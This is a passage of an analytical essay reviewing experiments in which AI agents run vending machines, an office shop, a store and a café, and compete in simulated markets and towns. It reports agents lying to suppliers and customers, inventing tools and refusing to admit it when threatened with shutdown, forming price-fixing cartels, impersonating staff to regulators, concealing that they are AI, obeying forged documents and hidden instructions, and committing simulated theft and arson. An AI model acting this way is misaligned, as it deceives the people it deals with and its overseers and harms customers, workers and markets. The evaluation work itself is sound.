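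The people at risk could also set the price of a harm themselves. The thesis borrows an example from the writer Seb Krier in which a delivery vehicle's agent pays residents' agents a small fee for polluting their street. In a challenge, data owners could similarly announce in advance how much compensation they would want for a leak, and an agent could decline to handle data if a leak would cost too much. However, some owners would ask for absurd sums, and others would never learn that their data had leaked.

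If leaks have any price, an agent may choose to leak and pay it. If that is unacceptable, the organisers can disqualify every agent that leaks and rank the rest by profit, which makes B the winner. But one accidental leak in a month of trading would then outweigh everything else the agent did, so the safest plan might be to trade very little.

### Do more rules make the test structured?

A penalty for leaks doesn't by itself make a challenge structured. The private-list puzzle has such a penalty, but there would still be no known best strategy for running a business under the same penalty.

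Rules can also exclude a great many plans and still leave plenty. If ten rules each ruled out 90% of the 10^30 price lists from the earlier example, 10^20 would remain. The kind of rule the organisers add matters more than how many plans it excludes. "Do not reveal customers' addresses" prohibits a harm but leaves the method open, so the agent can encrypt the addresses, never collect them, or sell only to people who come to the shop. If the rule were instead "Encrypt all customer data", an agent that chose not to collect the data would get no credit for it and might even lose points.

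Points for good behaviour have the same effect as the points for negotiating. If a score rewards bookkeeping, politeness, punctual delivery and sound encryption, agents will compete to resemble the business its designers had in mind. The organisers can still record all of these to help explain the results, as long as they don't award points for them.

Even with a sensible penalty for leaks, scoring agents on two axes will miss some harms. ARIA uses "security" to mean respecting the policies an agent has been given, so whoever writes those policies has to anticipate each harm. The agent that sold warranties and ignored the claims may have a perfect security score, because it revealed nothing. The organisers could ban that trick the following quarter, but some agents may have found another by then.

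## What have AI agents done when told to run a business?

In the tests closest to ARIA's autonomous business, an agent is given some money and a shop and told to make a profit. The first tests used a simulated vending machine, and later ones have used real fridges, a store and a café. In nearly all the cases here, one agent or a team of agents under a single owner runs the business, without rival agents.

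Most of the evidence comes from Andon Labs, ARIA's partner on the Arena, and from Anthropic, whose Claude models ran many of the shops. Both mostly report on their own systems. They publish plenty of embarrassing details, which suggests candor, but they also choose what to report. Journalists have looked at some of the shops for themselves.

### A simulated vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave each agent $500 and a simulated twelve-slot vending machine that cost $2 a day to run. The agent could search the web, email wholesalers, check its money and stock, and keep notes. To fill the machine, set prices or collect the cash, it had to instruct a second agent, which stood in for the people or robots who would do the physical work.

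A language model wrote the wholesalers' replies using real information about them. A formula calculated each day's sales from the prices, the weekday, the weather and the range of products. A run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent couldn't pay the daily fee for ten days in a row. The score was the agent's net worth at the end, including unsold stock at its wholesale price. Each model had five runs, and for comparison one person made a single attempt without knowing the task beforehand.

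| | Average net worth | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 |
| One person | $844 | $844 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average result was more than twice the person's, but only three of its five runs ended with more than the starting $500. In its best run, Sonnet tracked each product's stock and how fast it sold. It also detected that sales rose at weekends, which the person had missed. This work combined bookkeeping, forecasting and purchasing, but the designers could have foreseen the weekend pattern because they had put it into the simulation.

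The bad runs usually began with a small mistake about time. The agent told its helper to fill the machine on the morning of the delivery date given in a supplier's email. The goods often arrived later that day, so the helper reported an error. The agent could have solved the problem by waiting. In one run, Sonnet instead announced that it was closing the business, then saw that a $2 fee was still leaving its account and tried to report this to the FBI as a financial crime. In its worst run, o3-mini spent about 1,300 messages describing its actions instead of calling its tools. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrongly concluded that a supplier had taken its money and sent nothing, and gave the supplier one second to pay over $30,000.

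In their better runs, Sonnet and o3-mini ordered goods, stocked the machine and sold them, so an inability to do the individual tasks doesn't explain these failures very well. In the bad runs, they didn't check one source of information against another, such as the delivery date against the actual inventory, and then treated a late parcel as a disaster.

The agents' failures don't seem to come from running out of memory. Their harness passed on only the most recent 30,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read) of a much longer history, but Sonnet stopped selling an average of 51 days after this memory filled up. Across nine models, Backlund and Petersson found little correlation between when the memory filled up and when sales stopped, and GPT-4o mini did worse with more memory.

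### A simulated year

All of those models are long out of date, and Andon has also replaced the test. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a version that lasts a full simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, late or failed deliveries, and customers who demand refunds. The score is the agent's money at the end of the year, averaged over five runs.

Futurism reported that early in 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged just over $8,000 from a starting balance of $500. Claude Opus 5 set the latest record of $11,182, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). TechRepublic describes this as a competitive run, so the result may not be strictly comparable with scores from an agent trading alone.

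Andon estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, and the record is only about 18% of that. A straight line fitted to the best Western models' results rises by about $799 a month, according to slides from an Andon talk that AI Engineer (2026) published. At that rate, going from the record to $63,000 would take more than five years, though there is no strong reason to expect the trend to stay linear.

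Newer models don't always do better. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 earned much less than several of its predecessors. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7, and in one run it spent over $9,000 on a "membership". It accepted prices about twice those Opus 4.7 negotiated. It also left its vending machine mostly empty while it rewrote the same strategy document about a hundred times.

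Andon got a much better result by telling Opus 4.8 to reason less. At the highest setting, the model produced about five times as much reasoning, which filled its context faster and forced the harness to condense its history more than twice as often. Andon suspects this made the model forget too much. If so, part of the problem was how the model and the harness worked together. But even at the lower setting, Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.7, so weaker bargaining and worse judgement about suppliers probably mattered too.

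The balance also doesn't show how honestly an agent earned it. Andon Labs caught some earlier Claude models lying about having paid refunds. It found no such lying in Opus 4.8, but Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes the next model it tested, Claude Fable 5, as a step back towards the earlier ones. TechRepublic reported that Opus 5 invented supplier bids during its record-setting run.

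An invented bid combines writing with bargaining if the agent uses it to push down another supplier's price. The designers presumably didn't specify this trick, but they were looking for something like it, since one slide in their talk is headed "Designing for Emergent (Mis)behavior". The trick probably wasn't new to the model, because human buyers have bluffed about better offers for centuries and their methods appear throughout the training data.

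### The shop in Anthropic's office

A simulation mostly contains the problems its designers put into it, and Andon says Opus 4.8 was often aware that it was in one. Anthropic and Andon had already had an AI agent run a business with real customers in spring 2025, in Project Vend. For about a month, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office with a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payments.

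The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and talked to customers over the office chat system. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Andon's staff filled the fridge for an hourly fee. The customers and goods were real, but Andon's staff also played the wholesalers without telling Claudius, whose email tool couldn't reach anyone outside the experiment.

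The shop lost money. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. For a while it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. It quoted prices for tungsten cubes without looking up what they cost, then sold them at a loss. It also gave away some items and let customers talk it into many discount codes.

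Some of these are component failures. The invented payment account, for example, would have been false however well Claudius coordinated with the rest of the business. The discounts were a different kind of failure, because Claudius could reason about prices but didn't apply what it concluded to later sales. When an employee pointed out that 99% of the customers were Anthropic employees, who all got 25% off, Claudius agreed that this was a problem and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Anthropic attributes much of this to the model's training as a helpful assistant, and some of it to poor tools and memory.

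Claudius also spent a night and a morning apparently convinced that it was a person. It promised to deliver products wearing a blue blazer and red tie, and when employees questioned this, it tried to email Anthropic's security team. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered this.

The best candidate for an unplanned combination is the shop's trade in special orders. One employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others followed, and another suggested taking orders in advance. Claudius then announced a "Custom Concierge" service, which used its search tool to find unusual goods and the chat system to sell them. Anthropic had told Claudius that it could go beyond snacks but surely hadn't planned for it to sell tungsten. Claudius didn't think of the service alone either, because customers had suggested both the product and the sales method. An examiner trying to find out who planned a combination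 would therefore have to check the customers as well as the trainer, the builder and the designer. This combination didn't help the shop, since the cubes caused its biggest loss.

### Seven machines and a happy hour

By August 2025, Andon had seven real vending machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms. Its agents had sold more than $14,000 worth of goods in total, or about $2,000 a machine. None had made a meaningful profit, even though Andon's staff regularly stepped in, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025).

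In one case, a customer asked an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 to include trust and business scores in every message. The agent then held a happy hour in which everything cost $1, including a Tesla Cybertruck. It sold one customer $50,000 of credit for $1,000 and let him pay the $1,000 out of that credit. By its own count, the orders would have cost over $493,000 to fulfil, against $40 in revenue. It cancelled orders only after somebody asked whether the sale made financial sense and the agent asked Andon for advice.

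Andon Labs thinks the agent was trying harder to raise the customers' scores than its own profit. Even if the organisers of a challenge choose a sensible reward, an agent might pursue a different one because a customer suggested it.

Another failure came from the harness, which showed the agents only the names of the people writing to them. Someone therefore created a profile identical to an Andon employee's and persuaded an agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each. No order went through, because a person still had to approve the purchase. Even a much better model might have been fooled, since the two accounts would have looked the same to it.

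The agents also gave false accounts of their own work. An agent based on GPT-5 claimed to use an internal tool to fill Amazon shopping baskets. The tool didn't exist, but when an Andon employee asked about it, the agent supplied a name and a list of inputs. It didn't admit the truth even after he warned that Andon might shut the agent down. An examiner who wants to know which capabilities an agent combined should therefore check the record of its tool calls rather than rely on the agent's account.

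### Checklists, a chief executive and a clothes designer

In a second phase, Anthropic moved Claudius to newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, and expanded the business to New York and London. Anthropic's December 2025 update, *Project Vend*, reports that weeks with a loss became rare. The Decoder also describes the business as profitable by then, but reports deep flaws in the agents' autonomy.

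Claudius now had a system for tracking customers and orders, an inventory that showed what each item had cost, and a web browser for comparing suppliers. It could also send payment links, so that customers paid before it ordered anything. It still could not make purchases by itself, so a person had to check each one.

One of the most useful changes was an instruction for Claudius to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before quoting them for a new product. Prices went up and deliveries got slower, but the quotes became more realistic. This supports the idea that many of the first shop's failures were failures of coordination, since Claudius could already search the web and write quotes but hadn't reliably searched first. The builders chose this sequence, so the improvement shows good management by Anthropic as much as new ability in the agent.

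Anthropic also gave Claudius a chief executive, an agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, which cost the business more per sale than a discount would have. At night, the two agents sometimes wrote each other long messages about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic suspects the business made money despite Cash. Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots, so it was poorly suited to catching Claudius's mistakes.

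A third agent, Clothius, was more successful. It designed and ordered custom T-shirts, hats and other merchandise, many of which made a decent profit. This let Claudius concentrate on food and drinks. Clothius even made money on some tungsten cubes, helped by a laser etching machine that Andon had bought to engrave them. Anthropic attributes Clothius's success partly to the clear division of roles. If that is right, adding an agent with its own job and tools helps more than adding a supervisor that reasons the same way as the agent it supervises.

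But the evidence for this is thin. Anthropic kept changing the models, tools and instructions during the same months, so it's impossible to tell from its sales figures what effect each change had. The customers, who were Anthropic employees, had also grown tired of asking for discounts.

The agents remained easy to trick. Cash agreed to a contract fixing the price of onions in advance, until an employee explained that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius offered someone a security guard job at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. When Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters test the setup, the reporters faked a document in which the company's board suspended Cash's authority and all profit-making. Cash gave in after discussing it with Claudius, and everything was free again, according to a passage from the Journal quoted on Hacker News. Having two agents didn't help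 here, because neither could check whether the board had really met.

### A store and a café

By April 2026, Andon Labs considered vending machines "too easy" for the best models, according to a post quoted in Feedbagel's *Andon Labs Gives AI Control of San Francisco Retail Store*. The company signed a three-year lease on a store in San Francisco and put $100,000 in a bank account. It then gave Luna, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a debit card and instructions to make a profit, RetailOwner reports.

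Luna came up with the concept, set the prices, bought the stock, hired staff and commissioned a mural, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*, which relies on Andon's own post. The odd stock included an imitation Connect Four, four copies of a book about mushrooms and many candles, according to a press report quoted by RetailOwner. This coverage of the opening describes what Luna chose but doesn't show whether customers wanted to buy it.

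Andon's second experiment of the spring was a café in Stockholm, which opened on 18 April, according to Business Today (2026). Its manager, Mona, runs on Google's Gemini. Euronews (2026) reports, citing Andon, that Mona obtained permits, designed the menu, found suppliers and recruited staff. It posted the job advertisements, interviewed applicants and decided whom to hire. People make and serve the coffee.

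This takes a much broader mix of abilities than Claudius needed, and doing all of it without step-by-step instructions would be impressive. But the combination was planned. Anyone opening a café needs permits, staff and coffee, and Andon set up the experiment to see whether an agent could manage it.

Luna and Mona both used ordinary business tools to mislead people about who was writing. Luna didn't tell some job applicants that it was an AI when it judged that disclosure would hurt its chances of hiring them, according to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*. Mona emailed city regulators in the names of two employees, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. Andon probably hadn't asked for either behaviour, but it could have foreseen them because its vending agents had been inventing colleagues and documents since 2025.

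Mona's mistakes with supplies were partly failures of coordination. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon's report that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café that has no stove. It knew how to order eggs but hadn't checked the order against the kitchen's equipment. When the staff objected, it suggested a high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. That mistake looks more like a gap in its knowledge of cooking. When fresh tomatoes spoiled too quickly, it ordered 22.5 kg of canned ones for the sandwiches. The baristas began displaying such purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

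The café took in 44,000 Swedish kronor (about $4,700) in its first two weeks, which PYMNTS presents as a boom. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) later reported sales of more than $5,700, but also that less than $5,000 of the original budget was left. That budget had been over $21,000, according to TBS Graduates' *AI manages Swedish café while humans still brew the coffee*, and much of the money went on setting up the café. These setup costs make the first weeks look worse than an ordinary month, so it is too early to call the business a failure.

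The café's sales may also overstate how well the AI ran it. Euronews found that many customers came because an AI was in charge, and they would have had less reason to visit a café with the same menu and a human manager. Sales in ARIA's Arena may be inflated in the same way if it sells real goods to curious visitors.

### How much did the agents run by themselves?

Petersson told Fortune (2026) that Andon's agents run real businesses without a single human decision-maker. That is true of many daily decisions. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in the voice of the store's agent, Luna, claims that Luna makes dozens of them a day, mostly without human input, and asks "the Board" when its tools break or it is unsure about strategy. A log of the decisions would be better evidence than Luna's account, given how Andon's other agents described their tools.

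People also decided to open the businesses, signed the leases and supplied the money. An Andon representative told the news agency AFP that the company would have stepped in if Mona had offered poor wages at the café, according to Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*. It didn't need to, because the pay was good. But a barista told AFP that Mona messaged him at all hours of the night, forgot his holiday requests and regularly asked him to pay for purchases himself. The staff therefore bore some of the burden of Mona's mistakes, which might never appear in the café's accounts.

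Petersson now doubts that people could do much better than AI at running vending machines, at least. But Andon estimates that a strong human strategy would earn several times the best model's score in the simulation. Both could be right, since an office fridge has a limited number of customers and even a brilliant manager couldn't sell them much more. However, both judgements come from the company that runs the tests, and a contest between a human shopkeeper and an agent in the same office would be more convincing.

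The newer agents still have trouble keeping track of their work. When an agent called Vendo received dozens of requests before a conference, it lost several orders and marked some goods as bought when they weren't. It then rushed to order everything the night before, and the goods arrived just in time, according to The Executive Brief's *Anthropic’s vending machine became an AI café in just 12 months*. Petersson said the agent is very good at a single task but gets overwhelmed by a hundred at once. The mistake resembles one that ruined many runs in 2025, when agents treated parcels as delivered before they had arrived. Vendo recovered, though, while the older agents often gave up or threatened to sue.

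Bengt, another of Andon's agents, may have done something closer to what ARIA hopes to find. It works in the company's office and has access to email, money, a phone, a camera and the internet. According to the podcast Latent Space, it traded Amazon purchases for data to train face recognition, turning a shopping tool into a way of collecting data. The trade was unplanned only if nobody at Andon had suggested it or asked Bengt to recognise faces, which should be possible to check in the log of its instructions and messages.

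Researchers have since built similar tests around online shops, a supermarket and a cross-border trading business. According to *AutoVend* (2026), a paper on a newer vending benchmark, some of these tests go beyond the final result by scoring parts of the business separately or tracing gains and losses to particular actions. In Mona's case, this kind of record could separate the money lost on unusable food from the cost of opening a café, which any manager would have had to pay.

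## What has appeared when many agents share a market or a society?

Claudius, Luna and Mona dealt with customers and suppliers but had no AI rivals. Agents that share a market can do things a lone agent can't, such as fix prices, start a price war or pick up each other's bad habits.

When agents collude or deceive, there are at least three possible explanations. They may have worked out the strategy from their situation. They may have copied a pattern from their training data, which contain many examples of cartels and con artists. Or the prompt and the rules may have led them to it. More than one of these can be true, since an agent could have learned in training what a cartel is, worked out that forming one would be profitable, and done so because the rules allowed it.

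### Vending machines side by side

In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AIs compete to earn the most from real businesses they think up themselves. In Vending-Bench Arena, the multiplayer version of Andon's year-long simulation, agents compete for the same simulated customers. Each agent runs its own vending machine at a shared location, and customers almost always pick the cheapest option. The agents can email each other, trade goods and use a tool to report one another for unfair behaviour. The system prompt tells each agent to "do whatever it takes" to have as much money as possible after a year.

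Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives the results of four games between three new models, along with what each model earned with no rivals:

| | Average balance alone (six runs) | Average balance in the Arena (four games) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |

All three earned less when they had to share customers, as one would expect. Sol's earnings fell by 27% and Grok's by 25%, but Opus's fell by only 12%, so Grok's lead over Opus disappeared. The $164 gap between Grok and Opus in the Arena is far too small to show which is better after four games. Sol won three of the four.

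Andon Labs lists Claude Opus 5's $11,182 among the solo results, so TechRepublic was wrong to suggest that it came from a competitive run. GPT-6 Astra has since raised the solo record to $15,515.

### Price-fixing

The Arena became known for its cartels early in 2026. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, Claude Opus 4.6 organised one that raised the price of bottled water to $3. The fan site Claude World adds that Opus 4.6 recruited all three rivals, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. Opus 4.6 also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and denied it months later. It sold chocolate bars at a steep markup to rivals that badly needed stock.

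Later Claude models also took part in price-fixing, to varying degrees. Opus 4.8 agreed to one price-fixing deal and raised its main drinks by about 34%. Andon Labs reports that it often threatened a price war against agents that didn't keep to the agreed prices. In five games between Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its games.

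A believable threat of a price war keeps the members of a cartel from undercutting each other, and Opus 4.8 made such a threat. Suppose two machines sell a drink that costs them $1, and 100 customers a day buy from whichever is cheaper, or split evenly if the prices match. At an agreed price of $3, each machine earns $100 a day. An agent that secretly drops to $2.90 gets every customer and earns $190. If its rival then retaliates and both end up at $1.10, they each earn $5 a day. The cheat gains $90 once and loses $95 on every later day, so cheating pays only on the last day of the year.

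Real agents don't always calculate this well or account for retaliation by their rivals. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across its runs, compared with two for the GPT model and one for Kimi.

Sellers outside a cartel can do even better than its members. If two machines hold their price at $3, a third can charge $2.90 and take all the customers. This may partly explain why Fable 5 finished behind both rivals in those five games, although it started every cartel. Fable 5 may also have been worse at the rest of the job, since it did worse than Opus 4.7 in solo runs too.

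### GPT-5.5 and the Claude models

Andon first ran GPT-5.5 in the Arena against Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 made more money and behaved better. When it told a supplier what others were charging, it gave real prices, while Opus 4.7 made them up. Both received hundreds of refund requests for faulty items. GPT-5.5 paid all of them and Opus 4.7 paid none. On this evidence, GPT-5.5's honesty didn't stop it from making more money.

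Andon found GPT-5.5 taking part in price cartels in that earlier test, but it refused every invitation to join one in the five later games with Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. Either the change of rivals affected its behavior, or five games were too few to see it join a cartel again.

The September games are evidence against the conclusion that OpenAI's models trade honestly and Anthropic's don't. Andon Labs found that Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times and never took part, and the other two models didn't collude either. GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon caught lying to suppliers. It also kept goods it had never been charged for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw.

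Opus 5.5 also still lied. In one solo run, it had paid $1.35 per soda but told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, a discount it had requested and been refused. The new supplier matched the invented price. In another run, it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as what its previous distributor had charged. Andon counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context at the time or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. Both statements meet that definition, which excludes honest mistakes.

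Those lies happened in solo runs, so rivalry can't have caused them. Price-fixing is better evidence of how sharing a market affects agents' behavior, because it requires more than one seller.

### Where did the cartels come from?

The idea of a cartel certainly came from training, since the agents could name the offence. Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" before trying it anyway, and Opus 5 recognised that it could violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law.

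The agents did, however, fit the idea to their situation by picking partners, choosing prices and threatening those who broke the agreement. Opus 5.5 did the same with its invented quotes, calculating its 0.79 discount from prices it had really paid. So there is some evidence that the agents worked things out themselves, but only for the details. It is also hard to tell how much of the reasoning was new, because textbooks explain why cartels are profitable as well as what they are.

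The rules also affected what Opus 4.8 did. It made one deal after considering whether anyone would report it and noting that nothing in the simulation prohibited price coordination. It refused another deal because it was "probably against the rules". Andon Labs concludes that Opus 4.8 mostly turned down unethical actions because it feared the consequences, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 had cited ethics. A clear ban with a penalty might therefore have stopped Opus 4.8 from coordinating prices.

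But the prompt can't be the whole explanation, because models with the same instruction to do whatever it takes behaved very differently. Opus 5 formed six cartels in six games, while Opus 5.5 formed none. Opus 5.5 kept considering a cartel, so it clearly recognized the opportunity, and the difference lies in what the models were willing to do. They presumably share much of their training text and differ more in how Anthropic trained them afterwards. The prompt could still be necessary for cartels to form. Replaying the games with an instruction to run an honest, profitable business would show whether Opus 5 still proposed one.

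An agent that talks to its rivals more often also has more chances to collude, and Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did. But Andon Labs found that Fable 5 also devoted more than twice as large a share of its emails to coordination. In other business simulations that Andon runs internally, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in ten.

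Andon's prompt only tells the agents to make money, whereas players of a bluffing game have agreed to be lied to. This difference weakens the objection that the agents' behavior is no more real misconduct than an honest person's bluffing in a game. However, Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a refund because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". According to AI Engineer's notes on a talk by Andon's Lukas Petersson, an evaluator can't tell whether such a test shows how an agent would treat a real customer or how it behaves when it thinks nobody can get hurt.

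### Agents that trade on people's behalf

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold real belongings for 69 of the company's employees, each of whom had $100 to spend. The agents made 186 deals, worth a little over $4,000 in total, and the employees then exchanged the goods. Counting both purchases and sales, each employee averaged between five and six deals.

Anthropic ran the market several times with the same people. In the run that counted, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time. In some of the other runs, people were randomly given either Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The people with Opus got better deals, but those with Haiku didn't seem to notice that they were worse off.

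This is the cleanest result here because people were assigned their models at random. Those with Opus could have been better negotiators or owned nicer things only by chance, so the model must have caused most of the difference. The instructions people gave their agents, such as to bargain hard, explain little of it, since they had no clear effect on prices or on whether things sold. The experiment can't show whether Opus reasoned better about each deal or had learned more about haggling in training.

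It matters more for the Arena that the losers didn't notice. If a person can't tell that their agent got a poor deal, organisers can't rely on complaints to find out which agents are exploited. They would need to run the same trade with a different agent and compare the results, as Anthropic did. But the traders in this case were colleagues trading cheap items in a friendly office, and strangers with more at stake may watch their agents more closely.

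*Magentic Marketplace* (2025), by Gagan Bansal and other Microsoft researchers, describes a larger, simulated market without people, in which 100 customer agents shopped among 300 business agents for things like restaurant meals and home improvements. The agents made individual purchases rather than trading for weeks, so the experiment didn't test for slow changes such as a cartel forming. The best models came close to getting customers the best possible result when the search tool found the right businesses, but they did worse with more realistic search.

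All the models tended to accept the first proposal they received. This bias gave businesses 10 to 30 times more advantage for replying quickly than for offering something better. Businesses in such a market would have good reason to spend money on faster replies and let the food get worse, which would harm the whole market even though neither the customers nor the designers wanted that.

The customer agents probably didn't work this out as a strategy, because taking the first offer is a poor way to shop unless waiting has a serious downside. The habit could come from training, as language models are often sensitive to the order in which they read their options. It could also come from the rules, which let offers arrive one after another and let a customer pay as soon as it liked one. Both explanations fit the fact that every model did it. Showing customers all the offers at once, in random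 order, would help to distinguish the two explanations. If the agents still favoured the top offer, arrival times couldn't be the cause.

The models differed much more when some of the businesses were dishonest. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every kind of manipulation the researchers tried. GPT-4o and two smaller open models sent all their payments to the dishonest businesses when those businesses hid instructions in their messages. The market's rules were the same for every model, so the rules can't explain the difference. These models are old, and newer ones may do better, but ARIA's red teams will be paid to look for this sort of weakness.

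### Five towns with the same rules

Emergence AI's *Emergence World*, published in May 2026, is closer to a society than a market. Ten agents live in a simulated town with more than 40 places, including a library and a town hall. They have jobs such as scientist, engineer or conflict mediator, keep diaries, remember their relationships and vote on proposals, which need 70% approval to pass. The town has no overall goal, but each agent must keep earning energy or die.

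Emergence AI, the company that built the platform, started five such towns with the same roles and rules and ran them for about 15 days. Four had a single model behind all ten agents, and the fifth had a mixture:

| Model | Recorded crimes | Fate of the town |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | All ten agents alive on day 16 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | Crimes still rising at the end of the run |
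| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | Collapsed after about 4 days |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | All agents dead within 7 days |
| Mixed | 352 | Seven agents died, and crime levelled off |

The totals are misleading as a ranking. Grok's 183 crimes in about four days and Gemini's 683 in fifteen both come to roughly 46 a day, so Gemini's town had more crime mainly because it lasted longer. GPT-5-mini's agents committed almost no crimes, but they also didn't do what was needed to stay alive, so they had less time to commit any. Emergence AI suggests that mixing models may partly restrain an escalation, because the mixed town's total was in the middle. A simpler explanation is that only three agents were left there to commit crimes or be victims of them.

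The Claude town was peaceful, but its agents rarely disagreed. They cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% of them in favour, which Emergence AI calls a rubber stamp. Ten copies of one model probably shouldn't count as ten independent voters, and ARIA could have the same problem if most of the businesses in its Arena run on the same model.

All five towns had the same rules, which explicitly prohibited theft, violence, arson and deception, so the rules alone can't explain why one town had no crimes and another had 683. The agents' tools made the crimes easy to think of, because they included ready-made actions for punching, intimidating and setting fire to things, alongside hugging and waving. An agent that burned down a building had picked an action from a menu rather than combining its abilities in an unforeseen way. Agents also needed energy, which gave them a reason to steal. A town with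 the same models, plenty of energy and no arson tool would show how much of the disorder came from the set-up.

It would also be rash to draw conclusions about the companies behind the models, because the comparison doesn't separate differences between developers from differences in model size. Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini are small, cheap models in their families, while Claude Sonnet is mid-sized.

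### Good agents in bad company

Claude agents committed no crimes in a town with only Claude agents, but they resorted to theft and intimidation in the mixed town. Emergence AI concludes that safety is a property of the whole ecosystem rather than of a model, and that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers.

This is emergence in the group sense, because Claude committed crimes when it shared a town with other models but not when every agent was Claude. The roles and rules were the same in both towns, so the difference must have come from the other models or from chance. Emergence AI ran each configuration several times and says the broad pattern held, but its figures come from one run that it considers representative. It also says it isn't making causal claims about the models, although its term "contamination" implies a cause.

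The other agents could have influenced the Claude agents in several ways. The Claude agents may have concluded that they would starve if they stayed honest among thieves. They may have been defending themselves. Or, because language models are built to continue patterns, they may have stolen because their memories were full of thefts. Putting Claude among scripted neighbours would help distinguish these explanations. If it began to steal when its neighbours stole only from each other and energy was plentiful, need and self-defence would be unlikely explanations. If it stole only after losing its own energy, imitation would look less likely. Moving it to neighbours it hadn't met before would show whether it kept stealing.

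Emergence AI also describes an agent called Mira, which cast the deciding vote for its own removal from the town and, in its diary, called the vote "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". Mira could do this only because the designers had supplied a diary tool, a voting tool and a rule that let the town remove its members. The diary entry resembles the ending of a novel, and the model behind Mira was probably trained on many novels. The vote was certainly not a strategy for staying alive. The same crisis would have to be rerun many times to find out whether the vote reflected anything more than the style of the diary.

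All of this comes from a company's description of its own platform. The company ends by arguing that AI systems need formally verified safety architectures (safeguards backed by mathematical proof). That may be a good idea, but the company didn't test any in the five towns, so the results don't show that such safeguards would have prevented any of the fires.

### Agents that write their own rules

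Agents can also coordinate on a much larger scale than in these towns. In August 2026, METR investigated an OpenAI evaluation in which hundreds of agents had coordinated without being asked to.

ARIA wants agents to coordinate in ways their owners can check. One exploratory project it funded before revising its thesis studied whether agents can design, negotiate and follow their own rules for dealing with each other. Samuele Marro, Angelo Huang and Emanuele La Malfa had pairs of language-model agents that didn't trust each other negotiate contracts. The agents then turned these into smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that carry out an agreement automatically. In the interview *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*, Marro says the agents came up with useful contracts and could enforce them this way. The interview gives no figures for how often they succeeded or how good the terms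 were.

Mechanism design, the field in the title, is the branch of economics about designing rules under which selfish people still produce a good result. Suppose a supplier could save £30 by shipping goods without cooling. The two agents might agree that the supplier deposits £50 and forfeits it if a sensor shows the goods got warm. Cheating then costs the supplier, on average, £50 times the chance of getting caught, so the supplier is better off being honest if that chance is above 60%. The agents would have to find a deposit big enough to deter cheating but small enough for the supplier to accept.

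Marro's claim that agreements enforced this way "cannot be undermined" is too strong. A blockchain can guarantee that a program runs as written, but the agents may have written it badly. The program's only evidence of whether the goods were warm is the sensor's reading, which somebody could falsify by putting the sensor in a fridge.

The agents made contracts because of the prompt, since the researchers set out to study them. Deposits, penalties and smart contracts are also common in the training data. Only the particular terms could be the agents' own contribution, and judging those would require seeing the contracts and comparing them with standard templates for the same situation. The project did go further than the vending machines in one respect, because its agents could write a penalty into the deal, while Opus 4.8 had to threaten its partners with a price war to make them keep their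 word.

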